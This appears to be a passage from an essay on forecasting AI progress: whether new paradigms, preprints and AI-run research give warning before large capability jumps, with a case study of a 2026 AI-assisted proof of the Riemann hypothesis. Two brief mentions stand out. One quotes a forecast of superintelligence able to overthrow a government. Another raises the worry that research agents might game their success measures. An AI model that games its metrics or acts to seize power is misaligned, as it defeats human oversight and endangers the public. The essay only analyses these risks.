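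How much warning there was before computers beat the best Go players depends on which programs count as earlier versions. In one training run, AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in 25 hours. Someone following only that run would have had about a day's notice, rather than the years available to people who followed Go programs in general. Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two with vast amounts of compute. That would be a sharp change, but not one that a small team with one GPU could produce without warning.

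Greenblatt also expects researchers to combine early versions of a new paradigm with language models, which would blend its first gains into existing trends. Mamba and delta-rule attention reached large models this way, as parts of hybrids. But both still learn by predicting text, so their history is weak evidence about a system that learns differently. AlphaZero's tree search is a closer comparison, and DeepSeek could not make it work for R1. Byrnes thinks imitation would hold back a brain-like learner, and that the brain's other tricks are either irrelevant to language models or already known to their developers.

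Another commenter argued that evolution generally builds complex organs from changes that each help on their own, so if the brain's algorithm combines 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should already be useful. A third person replied that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's own answer seems stronger. He argued that half of the brain's algorithm might be very useful to a rat, but in AI research not many people would notice it until it did something that language models can't.

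Watching preprints is most useful if Christiano and Greenblatt are right. Successive papers would show one family of methods improving on the same tests, and a forecaster could raise the estimate a little each time. Attention and preference learning developed this way, but a few past successes don't show that a very different system would. Gradual progress can also be fast, and even ten separate warnings would be of little use if they arrived a month apart. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's current view: unless developers slow down, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

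### Whether a new paradigm would continue the trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander addresses people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last comparable advance, one version of the rule gives the chance that the next one takes more than *t* further years as

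P(wait > *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The median wait is then *a* years, with a one in four chance of waiting less than *a*/3 years. The Transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a one in four chance of waiting less than three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a one in four chance of waiting less than about five.

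These numbers depend almost entirely on which past advance the new one has to match. Alexander's landmarks also include the extra computation used by reasoning models (2024), which would give a median of two years, and the first neural networks (1950s), which would give about 70. The rule also ignores everything else we know about the field, such as whether anyone has a promising candidate. Alexander calls the result a useful upper bound because there are more researchers than before and AI itself can contribute. But the same formula gives a one in ten chance that an advance like the Transformer takes more than 81 years. Lindy's Law is a fair reply to someone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose which preprints to read.

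Alexander expects that if scaling stalled, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried out known proposals, and then scaling would continue from where it had stopped and at the same rate. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. If a new paradigm could use those data centres at once, the long lags before attention and mixtures of experts improved frontier models would overstate how much warning the next paradigm will give.

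OpenAI's recent history partly supports him. While its pretraining loss hardly moved, the company kept improving its models with reinforcement learning, which was not a new idea. But reinforcement learning improved models that OpenAI could already build. A new paradigm would have to start again, and the published candidates are well behind the models they would replace. Masked diffusion needs about 13 times as much training compute to reach the same loss, and HRM-Text scored far below the original GPT-4 on general knowledge. Even MiniMax, which was only changing its attention mechanism, took eight months to go from rejecting one efficient design to publishing another. There is also no good reason to expect progress to continue at the old rate after a paradigm change, since the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed how quickly error falls with compute.

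### What a promising paper adds to a trend

Past capability gains include the effect of every new idea that developers adopted. Anyone who extrapolates those gains is already assuming a steady supply of new ideas, so raising the forecast for each promising paper would count the same progress twice. A paper should change the forecast only if promising papers are unusually common or if it belongs to a kind of research that contributed little to past gains.

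Suppose that 67 promising papers appear in a normal year and 15 percent of them prove useful. If each useful method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 and the savings multiply, the ten successes produce a trend of 2.6x a year. (In practice the savings would overlap.)

| Promising papers in the year | Share that prove useful | Useful methods | Gain from that year's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
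| 67 | 15% | 10 | 2.6x |
| 75 | 15% | 11 | 2.9x |
| 100 | 15% | 15 | 4.2x |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 2.6x |

If papers appear independently, the yearly count will often vary by about eight, so 75 papers could easily be due to chance. A count of 100 would be hard to explain by chance, but it would justify a higher forecast only if the additional papers were as good as the usual ones. If AI tools had merely made it easier to write papers that look promising, a smaller share would succeed and the forecast should not change.

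Learning that one of the 67 papers would definitely work would change a forecast only slightly. The expected number of successes would rise from 10 to about 10.9, and the year's expected gain would be about 8 percent larger, equal to one month of ordinary progress.

Very large advances, however, are rare. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain over the LSTM, and the Transformer alone accounts for most of it. One such advance in a decade is too few to show how often they happen, so convincing evidence of another would add a lot to a forecast. A steeper scaling curve across several model sizes would be more convincing than a large gain at one size. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be a more extreme case, because a trend made up of language models contains no examples of it.

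Preprints can also help a forecaster judge how long a stall would last. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that current methods stop improving within five years. The stall might last six months if good alternatives exist, for an expected delay of about five weeks, or five years if they don't, for an expected delay of one year. Research on alternatives can therefore matter to a forecast even before developers have a reason to use it.

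### Whether AI-run research shortens the lag

A trend can also mislead if the time from preprint to adoption is changing. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, largely by persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same skills, because companies mainly care whether a method works and usually don't need a theory of why it does. His example is the Transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier.

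Muon may be a better example, because the neglected paper is easy to identify. Tuddenham and colleagues published an optimizer in 2022 that needed only two changes to become Muon, which Jordan introduced about two years later. An AI system that tried small variations on thousands of neglected papers might have found Muon sooner.

The leading companies describe AI as a growing part of their research. Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considers AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, as Patel notes. Over the same summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased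 their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. These accounts show how much the companies use AI, but they don't measure how long a preprint's ideas take to be adopted.

METR, which sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, has better evidence of an acceleration. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders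 can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Faster progress inside a company may not shorten the whole path from preprint to adoption by the same factor. Muon took nine months to get from the speedrun to Kimi K2. Suppose researchers spent six of those months on experiments and engineering and three on the large training run. If AI doubled the speed of the experiments and engineering, the total would fall to six months, and a tenfold speed-up would cut it only to about three and a half. More frequent releases would also shorten the path, since a new architecture usually has to wait for the next pretraining run.

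A shorter lag would give forecasters less warning, but it would also make a method's absence from frontier models stronger evidence that the method isn't useful. Under the illustrative adoption speeds used earlier, a method that developers had ignored for a year had a 4.0 percent chance of being useful if adoption was medium-speed and a 1.6 percent chance if it was fast. A company whose AI agents tested every plausible preprint within weeks would belong in the fast category. Those agents could also go through decades of old papers, so some long-neglected work might be adopted with almost no warning.

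AI agents need a measure of success, and Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the problem is choosing one that can't be gamed. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as the loss on unseen text, and that general methods improve many measures at once. The Transformer began as a translation system, and developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. But pretraining loss and standard benchmarks have missed important differences between models, so agents that ran small experiments faster would produce more false positives as well as more successes. Forecasts of the overall effect differ. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts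 it above 50 percent.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replied to the argument that somebody would already have found a much better paradigm if one existed. He conceded that sudden, long-overdue breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, though he named wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He then noted that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He saw no reason to conclude that the proof had to be complicated, since it could be simple in hindsight and still very hard to find. He also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines and programming software.

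On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The next day, the community behind the proof-checking language Lean declared its "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

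The proof supports Byrnes's reply to his critics. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, yet in 2025 that record would have been a poor reason to think nobody was about to succeed. But the proof is not evidence that intelligence has a simple core. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans, although someone may still find a shorter one.

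The proof also counts against Byrnes's expectation about language models, since Claude supplied a crucial step in the argument, which a search engine doesn't do. But Alpöge chose the direction, so the proof doesn't show that Claude can run a research programme alone. It also doesn't show that AI could discover a new paradigm, because Lean can check every line of a proof, whereas researchers can only test a learning algorithm by experiment, and the result of a small experiment may not hold for a large model. Byrnes had also written that he might not care if language models found the new paradigm, because his main worry is what happens afterwards.

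AI's progress in mathematics gave warning in a way that fits the continuity view better than Byrnes's. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by autumn 2026 had solved another Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A forecaster who followed those results could have expected AI to solve more famous problems, but could not have learned from a preprint that the Riemann hypothesis was next.
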